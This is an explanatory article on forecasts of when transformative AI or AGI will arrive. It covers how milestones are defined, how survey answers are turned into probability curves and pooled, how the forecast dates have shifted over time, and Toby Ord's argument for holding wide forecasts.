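# When transformative AI will arrive: wide and two-peaked forecasts, and how to plan under them

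## What a forecast of the arrival date states

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive. People in the field call a forecast of the date a timeline, and informed people's timelines differ by decades. The philosopher Toby Ord compares two of them in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his middle estimate for the full automation of remote work.

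The two forecasters are predicting dates for different events, and a year alone leaves out how sure each of them is. It is therefore too early to ask who is right.

### The event

The best-known target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, but doesn't specify how much counts as most. One common survey wording describes machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A much higher bar is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive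 tasks.

Some forecasters prefer to ask when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, which sounds easier to check. The answer then depends on the jobs that are hardest to replace, including any that employers keep for people because someone must be legally responsible. The question is also about what AI is able to do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a similar threshold and adds that AI able to automate most such jobs would not necessarily automate them all at once, since there may not be enough computing power.

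Others forecast the automation of AI research, because AI that does this work could speed up all later progress. One example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its title gives both the event and the date. A single company could reach this milestone while daily life outside it stayed much the same.

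Civilisation-wide change is a different event. Ord has in mind the point at which AI could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this point because most plans need to produce results before it. His three markers could easily be reached years apart, and some other forecasters call AI transformative only if it accelerates economic growth tenfold.

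Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AI into stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; then firms use it in products and workflows; then it affects productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may well spread faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Wording alone can also shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle answer was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

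One person can give several dates without contradiction, because each date is for a different milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is best known for co-writing *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025. His group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts a series of milestones. An early one is the "automated coder". The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo thought the automated coder was 50% likely by late 2029 and TED-AI 50% likely by December 2030. His colleague Eli Lifland's 50% dates were early 2032 and January 2035. The gap between their forecasts grew from a little over two years for the automated coder to four years for TED-AI because Lifland also expected slower progress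 from the first milestone to the second.

None of these definitions is sharp. Ord thinks a concept like AGI is still useful for planning from a distance, though some critics conclude that it is useless. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from below but enter without being able to say at which step. The concept therefore works poorly once AGI is close. We may already be at that stage, since an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems qualify as AGI.

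### The spread of probability

Once the event is defined, a careful forecaster assigns a probability to every possible arrival date. These probabilities form a distribution, which can be graphed as a curve that is higher over the years when arrival is more likely.

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI, which peaks in 2028. This peak, called the mode, is the most probable single year for arrival. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that TED-AI will arrive by then, but the mode is easy to misread as the date by which the forecaster expects it to have arrived.

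The chance of arrival by a given date is the sum of the probabilities for all dates up to then. Plotting this running total against the date gives the cumulative form of the distribution, which never falls. The median is the date at which the total reaches 50%, which for Kokotajlo is in 2030. The 80% interval runs from the date at which the total reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%. Kokotajlo's runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, which leaves a one in five chance that arrival falls outside it.

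(These figures have since moved. Kokotajlo and Lifland both brought their TED-AI medians forward by about a year and a half in April 2026, and the group's August forecasts were slightly earlier again. The shape is what matters here.)

Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term. The first column of figures below is his, and the other two are calculated from it.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival in the term | Chance of arrival by the end of the term | Chance of arrival in the term, if it has not come earlier |
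|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | 35% |
| All later terms | 24% | – | – |

The last column gives the chance that TED-AI arrives during a term if it has not arrived before then. Seen from 2026, the term that begins in January 2033 has a 13% chance. But someone who reaches that month without seeing TED-AI can rule out the 63% that lay in earlier years. That leaves 37% of the original probability, and 13 out of 37 is about 35%. Forecasters usually express this as the annual chance, or hazard, which is the probability of arrival in a given year if it has not happened before. Spread evenly over four years, the 49% comes to about 15% a year and the 35% to about 10%. On this forecast, a decade without TED-AI should only moderately lower a person's estimate of the chance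 that it arrives in the next year.

A single year leaves out almost all of this information. Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining his curve to a smart policymaker, who finally replies that he has no idea when it will happen and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this reply undersells the forecast but summarizes it far better than "four years", which nearly everyone would take to mean between three and five.

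Comparing the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one can exaggerate the change, as press coverage of Kokotajlo's forecasts showed. When his scenario came out, his modal year was 2027, but his median had already slipped to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". When his group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that he had put off the date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that they had compared an old mode with a new median, or with the model's output when every input is set to its middle value, which can differ from both. Some had also mistaken Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's. The new median, December 2030, is almost four years after the old mode, 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but by much less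 than the headlines implied, with the median slipping by about two and a half years and the mode by about one.

### Wide, skewed and two-peaked

A distribution is wide if its 80% interval covers a long stretch of time. It is skewed if it stretches much further on one side of the median than on the other. Forecasts of AI tend to be both, because the arrival date cannot be earlier than now but can be arbitrarily late. Lifland's forecast for the automated coder in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a strong example. He put the 10% point in mid-2027, the median five years later in mid-2032, and the 90% point more than fifty years after that, in 2085.

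A two-peaked distribution has two separate periods of high probability, with a less probable period between them. A long tail doesn't make a second peak. In the table above, the 24% for all later terms is larger than the 13% just before it because it covers every term from 2037 onwards, each of which has only a small probability.

A forecaster with a real second peak might give 45% to arrival before 2032, 10% to the years from 2032 to 2045, and 45% to later dates, mostly around the middle of the century. The median is then about 2038, in the middle of the period the forecaster considers least likely. A summary with only the median and the 80% interval could look the same as one for a forecast with a single broad peak centred on 2038. Readers need the curve, or at least the probability for each period, to tell the two forecasts apart.

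### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

Width can also come from one forecaster's uncertainty or from disagreement between forecasters. Kokotajlo's interval of more than twenty years reflects his own uncertainty. The distance between his median and Erdil's is a disagreement, and it would exist even if each of them were quite certain. Individual uncertainty is often the larger of the two. In January 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland, who built their model together and use the same definition of TED-AI, had medians four years apart, a small gap compared with Kokotajlo's own interval. Ord finds something similar in forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra made in 2023 for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a good deal and had the same general shape, stretched by different amounts.

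People can seem to disagree about dates when their views are compatible. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that ten to twenty years is more likely than a few. Ord points out that both statements are true on his own distribution. The first speaker is drawing attention to a possibility that would matter a great deal, while the second is comparing probabilities. But some disagreements are real. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

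The distinction matters most when someone pools many forecasts into one curve. If half of a group expects arrival around 2030 and the other half around 2060, the pooled curve will have two peaks even though each member's own forecast has only one. Whether an outsider should adopt the pooled curve as her own view depends on how much she trusts each camp.

### Forecasts with an "if" attached

Many forecasts are conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates would from then on assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The group had previously been unclear, because its supplementary notes implied an allowance for slowdowns while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed none. A reader who thinks a pause is likely therefore has reason to expect later dates than the group publishes, and comparing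 its August figures with another forecaster's unconditional ones requires care.

A forecast can also be conditional on the event happening before some cut-off, often 2100. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and a median of 2060 if it does arrive by then. Her chance of arrival by 2060 is half of 80%, which is 40% rather than 50%, so her unconditional median is some years later.

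A model's output also rests on the unstated assumption that the model is right. Brendan Halstead, another member of the AI Futures Project, found that the group's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so he lowered his own estimates to 60% and 80%. Forecasters call this kind of final judgement "all things considered", and it is normally the one to quote.

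### What a planner does with the shape

Ord objects to single-number forecasts mostly because they are a poor basis for planning. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the most likely term for TED-AI to arrive is 2029 to 2033, with a probability of 35%. A government that prepared only for that term would be unready in the 28% of cases where TED-AI comes sooner, and would miss the chance to use the extra time in the 37% where it comes later.

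The same goes for a single project. Suppose a new research institute would start to produce useful work in January 2033. The full distribution gives it a 37% chance of being in time, which may be enough if the benefit is large, but anyone who has heard only "2030" will reject it as three years too late. For the person who puts 45% of her probability on each side of a thin middle, it might be sensible to prepare for the next few years and for the middle of the century, but to put little effort into preparing for 2038, her median date.

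## How wide published forecasts are, and how the method shapes them

Most published distributions for the arrival of AI begin with several hundred people each entering two or three numbers in a web form. An analyst uses each person's numbers to estimate a full probability curve, then combines the curves into one. The combined curve is wide whatever the analyst does, but how wide it is, and whether it could show a second peak, depends on choices that rarely appear in the headline.

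### The main surveys and panels

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. Respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a milestone the paper calls high-level machine intelligence. They had to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

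AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The 50% date was now 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received replies from about a tenth of them, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts draws on. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

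The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026. FRI asked how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If agreement comes by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave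 80%, with a median date of 2047 under the same condition.

Without that condition, the experts' chances are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the median in the later 2050s. (This is only approximate, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.)

The same panelists predicted how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Experts on average gave levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of 35%, while their median probability of AGI by 2039 was roughly 20%. Perhaps many of them think AI can matter as much as agriculture without passing FRI's demanding test for AGI. The gap may also come partly from comparing an average with a median, since a few very high probabilities pull up an average but hardly move a median.

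Much earlier dates come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later. In late July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with nearly two thousand forecasters on each. Metaculus settles such questions with a fixed list of tests, which an AI could pass while still being unable to do some occupation that FRI's definition includes. Forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose these.

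At the early extreme, some researchers think AGI is already here. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports an online poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. In the poll, AGI meant a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22% said it exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it exists or will exist within five years. The sample is small, and the poll is better evidence of how loosely people use the term than of when AGI will arrive.

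An older survey also produced early dates. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups, including the hundred most-cited AI authors and participants in an AGI conference, when machines would "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people asked, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

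| Forecast | When people answered | Event | 50% date | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 10% by 2022, 90% by 2075 |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 | – |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065, on the same condition |
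| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | – |
| Metaculus | To July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | – |

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organisers asked 123 participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty answered "more than 50 years" and another 50 answered "never". Three years later, participants at a conference for AGI enthusiasts gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040. The two surveys asked different questions, but the conferences also attracted different kinds of people.

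### Tasks or jobs, years or probabilities

Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" changes forecasts more than any other wording change in this literature. Grace and colleagues asked 774 respondents when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which they call full automation of labour. The 50% date was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. The gap was still 56 years in the next wave, for which Portfolio gives 2098 for occupations and 2042 for tasks.

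It is hard to see how both answers can be right, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Before the question about jobs, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about an occupation that is so hard to automate may lead respondents to give a later date for all jobs.

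Respondents may also have read the question about jobs as being about adoption, although the questionnaire told them to think about feasibility. In a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, Sarma and colleagues also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

A second effect appears within each question. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance that the milestone comes within a fixed number of years. Logically these are two ways of reading points off the same curve. The raw 2023 answers appear in Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis on AI Impacts' own site:

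| Event | Median answers from people asked for years | Median answers from people asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every job | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Researchers put the chance that machines can do every task within twenty years at either 50% or 30%, depending on which form they got. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the 50% date was 17 years away on one form and 34 on the other. Forms asking for probabilities have produced later dates in every wave. This may be because asking for a 90% date leads people to assume the event will become nearly certain at some point, whereas people asked about the next twenty years can enter a low number. Nobody knows which kind of form is more accurate,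 so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

In an earlier wave of its panel survey, FRI wanted the probability that AI progress by 2030 would be rapid. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it instead asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. These can be very different numbers. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 30% likely might expect nearly everyone to choose "rapid" if it happens and almost no one to choose it otherwise. Her best single guess at the percentage would then be close to zero. FRI corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings stand. The answer to the 2026 question about AGI is a probability, but it still concerns what panelists will say, and a panel could take some time to agree that AGI has arrived.

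### From three answers to a curve

Each AI Impacts respondent supplies three points. To get a full curve, the analysts fit a gamma distribution, in which the probability of arrival *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1)·e^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* sets the curve's shape and *θ* its scale. If *k* is greater than 1, the curve rises to a single peak and then tails off. Otherwise it falls from the start, so no choice of *k* and *θ* gives two peaks.

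A respondent who believes in two peaks therefore can't appear as one in the published results. Take the forecaster from the previous section, with 45% before 2032, 10% from 2032 to 2045 and 45% later. If asked in 2026 for her 10%, 50% and 90% dates, she might say 2027, 2038 and 2066. An ordinary skewed curve fits those dates well, so this form of question loses the dip between her two peaks before any curve is fitted. If asked instead for her chances within 10, 20 and 40 years, she might say 48%, 56% and 90%. Those answers do show the dip, with almost 5 percentage points a year in the first decade, less than 1 in the second and 1.7 after that, but fitting a gamma curve removes it.

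Adamczewski has other complaints about the gamma curve. With only two adjustable numbers, it usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers. The fitting method also gives an error near 100% no more weight than an equal error near 50%, so it sometimes ignores one answer altogether. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve was at 99.98% for that date. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. The respondents never saw the curves fitted to their answers.

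Adamczewski then replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed, so the gamma distribution isn't distorting AI Impacts' dates. This doesn't show whether individual researchers hold two-peaked views, because his curves also take the simplest smooth shape through the three points, and he wasn't looking for second peaks. An analyst could look for them in the half of the raw data that gives probabilities for fixed years. AI Impacts could also ask respondents whether they expect a lull.

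### Averaging people and averaging dates

Suppose one expert is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain it will arrive in 2100. Averaging their dates gives 2065, which both of them rule out. If we instead average their probabilities that it will have arrived by each year, we get 50% from 2030 until 2100 and 100% after that. This forecast preserves both opinions, with sharp peaks in the probability of arrival at 2030 and 2100.

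AI Impacts averages probabilities. Averaging years would hardly work with its data, because respondents can enter an enormous number of years. Among the people asked for dates, the median answer for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 20 years, while the mean was 1,310 years. For machines doing every job, the mean was about 784,000 years. Müller and Bostrom had a milder version of this problem, since their form allowed any year up to 5000. Their median for a 50% chance was 2040 and their mean was 2081. They also left out anyone who ticked "never", which 16.5% of respondents did for the 90% point, so the 2075 median for that point is somewhat too early as a summary of all responses.

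A third method is to take the median of all respondents' probabilities for a given year. Adamczewski prefers this method, though with "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He also pools the questions about tasks and jobs. The table shows how much these choices affect the results.

| Curve made from the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
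| Every job, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculation gives 2110 for the jobs question, where Grace and colleagues published 2116. The span from the 20% date to the 80% date is 79 years in the first row, almost 800 years in the second and 55 years in the third. A reader could reasonably take any of these spans as the measure of AI researchers' uncertainty.

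The median curve is narrower because it discards the most extreme answers, which also makes it poor at revealing two peaks. If 60% of a group expects arrival around 2035 and 40% expects it around 2090, the middle respondent always belongs to the first camp. The median curve is therefore close to 100% by 2045 and doesn't show the second camp, while the mean would show both.

There is some evidence that respondents fall into camps. For full automation of labour by 2080 or by 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another near one. He found no split this strong on the question about tasks. Even on the labour question, the pooled curve might have only one peak, because the doubters could be spreading their dates over many centuries.

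Researchers disagree widely. On the pooled questions, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. So a quarter of them think it practically impossible by then, and another quarter think it more likely than not. Adamczewski warns that some of this spread comes from the different forms of the question rather than from real differences of opinion, and that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

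### Biological anchors, a forecast built as a mixture

One person's model can also pool several forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the funder Open Philanthropy, was for some years the most influential forecast of transformative AI. Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. On one hypothesis, training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, around 10^24 operations before adjustments. On another, it takes as much as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, around 10^41. Three hypotheses in between assumed neural networks of roughly brain-like size trained on short, medium or long tasks, and a sixth started from the amount of information in the human genome.

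Each hypothesis came with its own broad distribution, and Cotra weighted them by how plausible she found them: 65% in total for the three neural-network hypotheses, 10% each for evolution and the genome, 5% for the human lifetime, and 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. The chance of arrival by a given year is then

P(by year *y*) = Σ *w*ᵢ · Pᵢ(computation needed in *y* ≤ largest training run that someone would pay for in *y*),

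where *w*ᵢ is the weight on hypothesis *i*. The computation needed falls over time as algorithms improve, and the affordable amount grows with spending and cheaper chips. Cotra's median came out at about 2050. Whether a mixture like this has one peak or several depends on how far apart the hypotheses are compared with their widths, and on how quickly the affordable amount passes through any gap between them.

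The forecast date depends as much on the economic inputs as on the biological estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters predicted some of those economic inputs. Combining their predictions with Cotra's original distribution for the computation needed gives about a 3% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100, with a median decades later than hers. The superforecasters also directly forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, giving a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100.

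In 2022, Cotra herself instead moved her median earlier, to about 2040. Forecasters have since relied less on biology and more on measured trends, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The AI Futures Project's model starts from that trend. According to Sarma and colleagues, models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s.

### How the dates have moved

The dates in surveys of researchers hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' 50% date for every task was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. A separate 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, also got 2060, for the slightly easier milestone of "every or almost every task". In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the date fell 13 years to 2047. A year later it was 2042. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of AI tend to cluster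 around 25 years away, whenever they are made. The 2023 date fits that pattern at 24 years away, but the 2024 date starts to depart from it at 18.

Faster progress on specific skills doesn't fully explain the 2023 jump. Grace and colleagues asked the same 32 questions about narrower tasks in both waves. Respondents brought forward 21 of the dates and put back 11, with an average change of one year. Over the same period, the forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks moved by 13 years, and the date for all jobs by 48. Respondents may have come to think that the last steps follow quickly from the earlier ones. Their answers to large, vague questions may also have reflected the excitement of late 2023.

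The forecast for full automation of labour also changed shape between 2016 and 2023. The 50% date moved earlier but the 10% date moved later, which means respondents in 2023 thought full automation less likely to arrive very soon, though more likely in the long run.

Most of these changes never reached a wider audience, which heard only the forecasts for tasks. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), which announced the 2022 wave, says that its 2059 figure (later corrected to 2060) was "biasedly not including" the answers about jobs. Adamczewski checked the first 20 papers that Google Scholar lists as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that quoted either date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

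Forecasters outside the surveys have also revised their dates, mostly to earlier ones. On Metaculus's questions about weak and strong AGI, Sarma and colleagues report a shift from fifty years away to five, even where the criteria include robotics. FRI's superforecasters now give about 40% by 2047, if their 80% is combined with their conditional median. The tournament's superforecasters gave 20.5% by 2050, but for a different definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland, however, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. When FRI asked its panel again after nine months about AI's impact by 2040, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level on the ten-level scale, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and the rest changed it by one level or less.

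Different forecasting methods agree on the direction of the general shift, but they are less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they give the shift more weight because of that agreement. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all watched the same products come out, and many of them read one another. Their agreement confirms that AI advanced faster over the past few years than people had expected. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen once the trend behind those advances ends.

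### How the short-range forecasts fared

The arrival date can't be checked yet, but some nearer predictions can, and the results don't favour either earlier or later forecasts. The 352 researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey also dated 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT had surprised the press, found that their predicted pace was "just right" overall, though AI still couldn't meet the milestones for laundry folding and Angry Birds.

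FRI's panel was too cautious on at least one measure. In a survey opened on 20 April 2026, FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR's time horizon. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's figure and came within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

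*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated, very roughly, that progress on the measurable ones had run at 65% of the predicted pace. That is a respectable score for a scenario many readers had dismissed as science fiction, but if the slower pace continued, each later step would arrive later than predicted.

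Such tests haven't yet shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted the year's benchmarks and other measures slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This makes sense if the two groups mostly disagree about something else, since a person can predict benchmark scores perfectly and still be wrong about whether high scores lead to automated research, or to an economy that runs without people.

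Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no stock of resolved long-range forecasts to use for calibration. Waiting for forecasts to resolve helps only slowly. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2022, and 2022 passed without such machines. That outcome was 90% likely if the median respondent was right, and 99% likely if a sceptic who gave a 1% chance was right. It therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1, which is very weak evidence, and later decades can't provide repeated trials of the same event.

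The surveys' median forecast moved 13 years in fourteen months. It is twice as far away when researchers fill in a different form, and more than half a century later when the question asks about "jobs" instead of "tasks". A forecast that varies this much can't be accurate to within a few years. Any date taken from these surveys needs a margin of at least a couple of decades, even before accounting for doubts about the researchers' expertise.

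## The argument for one wide distribution

Researchers' answers in the surveys shift with the wording of the question, which is one reason to distrust a precise date. Toby Ord gives another, which would hold even if every forecaster answered carefully. Informed people have disagreed for years about when AI will transform the world, and he thinks that anyone who takes this disagreement seriously should hold a wide forecast instead of siding with one group.

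### Ord's argument and his own forecast

In his Forethought essay, Ord points out that forecasters still differ by decades despite a lot of new evidence, even though most have moved their dates earlier. Someone who gives a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that any of the smart, informed people outside that range see things more clearly. Ord finds this unreasonable, because among equals the other person sees more clearly about half the time. Forecasters also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all the evidence and rules of thumb that the others rely on.

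He adds that many of these people are very unsure themselves. The 80% interval of Kokotajlo, a leading figure in the early camp, spans more than 20 years. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. So a person who defers to the experts takes on each expert's uncertainty as well as the disagreement between them.

Ord himself forecasts when AI will arrive that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. These figures imply an annual chance of about 3.5% until 2029, about 6% from then until 2038, and less than 2% on average from then until 2126. The forecast is very wide, but under it, transformative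 AI is still much more likely to arrive in a given year in the 2030s than in a typical later year.

The argument is against narrow forecasts, and it does little to settle where the median of a wide one should be. Ord counts Kokotajlo's forecast as wide too, although its median was 2030.

### When disagreement should widen a forecast

Ord thinks people "could do a lot worse" than to mix the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. Mixing means averaging the probabilities for each date, as AI Impacts does with its respondents. The spread of the result follows a simple rule, where variance is the square of the standard deviation:

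variance of the mixture = average variance of the forecasts + variance of their means

The second term, the disagreement, can only add width. Ord uses it to get from "experts disagree" to "the forecast should be wide", but it can add too much. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a proof by Hora that a mixture of two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. The mixture is too wide, and *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the result to forecasts of when something will happen. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the excess width grows in proportion to the experts' average disagreement.

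Suppose two researchers have independent evidence about the arrival date, each with a standard error of 10 years. One researcher's evidence points to 2040 and the other's to 2050. An equal mixture of their forecasts has a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of about 11 years, wider than either forecast. But someone who saw both sets of evidence would forecast 2045 with a standard deviation of only about 7 years. Two measurements this imprecise usually differ by about 10 years, and having both should make everyone more certain.

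Mixing does better when the experts are overconfident. A mixture of overconfident forecasts can be better calibrated than its members, a result the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) also credits to Hora. Some evidence suggests that experts often are overconfident. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) used data from 49 studies of expert judgement to test the main alternative to mixing, averaging the experts' dates instead of their probabilities. Averaging dates always gives a narrower forecast. In 28 of the 49 studies, a standard statistical test would reject the claim that this narrower forecast was accurate. Nobody knows whether AI forecasters are equally overconfident, because few of their long-range forecasts have resolved.

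The two halves of Ord's argument therefore partly substitute for each other. If forecasters are overconfident, their disagreement is a good reason to widen the forecast. But if they already express all their uncertainty, as Ord believes Kokotajlo does, then adding the disagreement counts some of that uncertainty twice. The double counting is probably modest when three curves overlap as much as those in his example.

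### Shared sources and the choice of experts

The researchers in the example had independent evidence, but AI forecasters read and talk to one another. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports an October 2022 survey that asked 91 users of two online forums whose views on AI timelines they deferred to. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, followed by a group of four that included Kokotajlo. Two of Ord's three experts were therefore among the people others deferred to. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey is now four years old.

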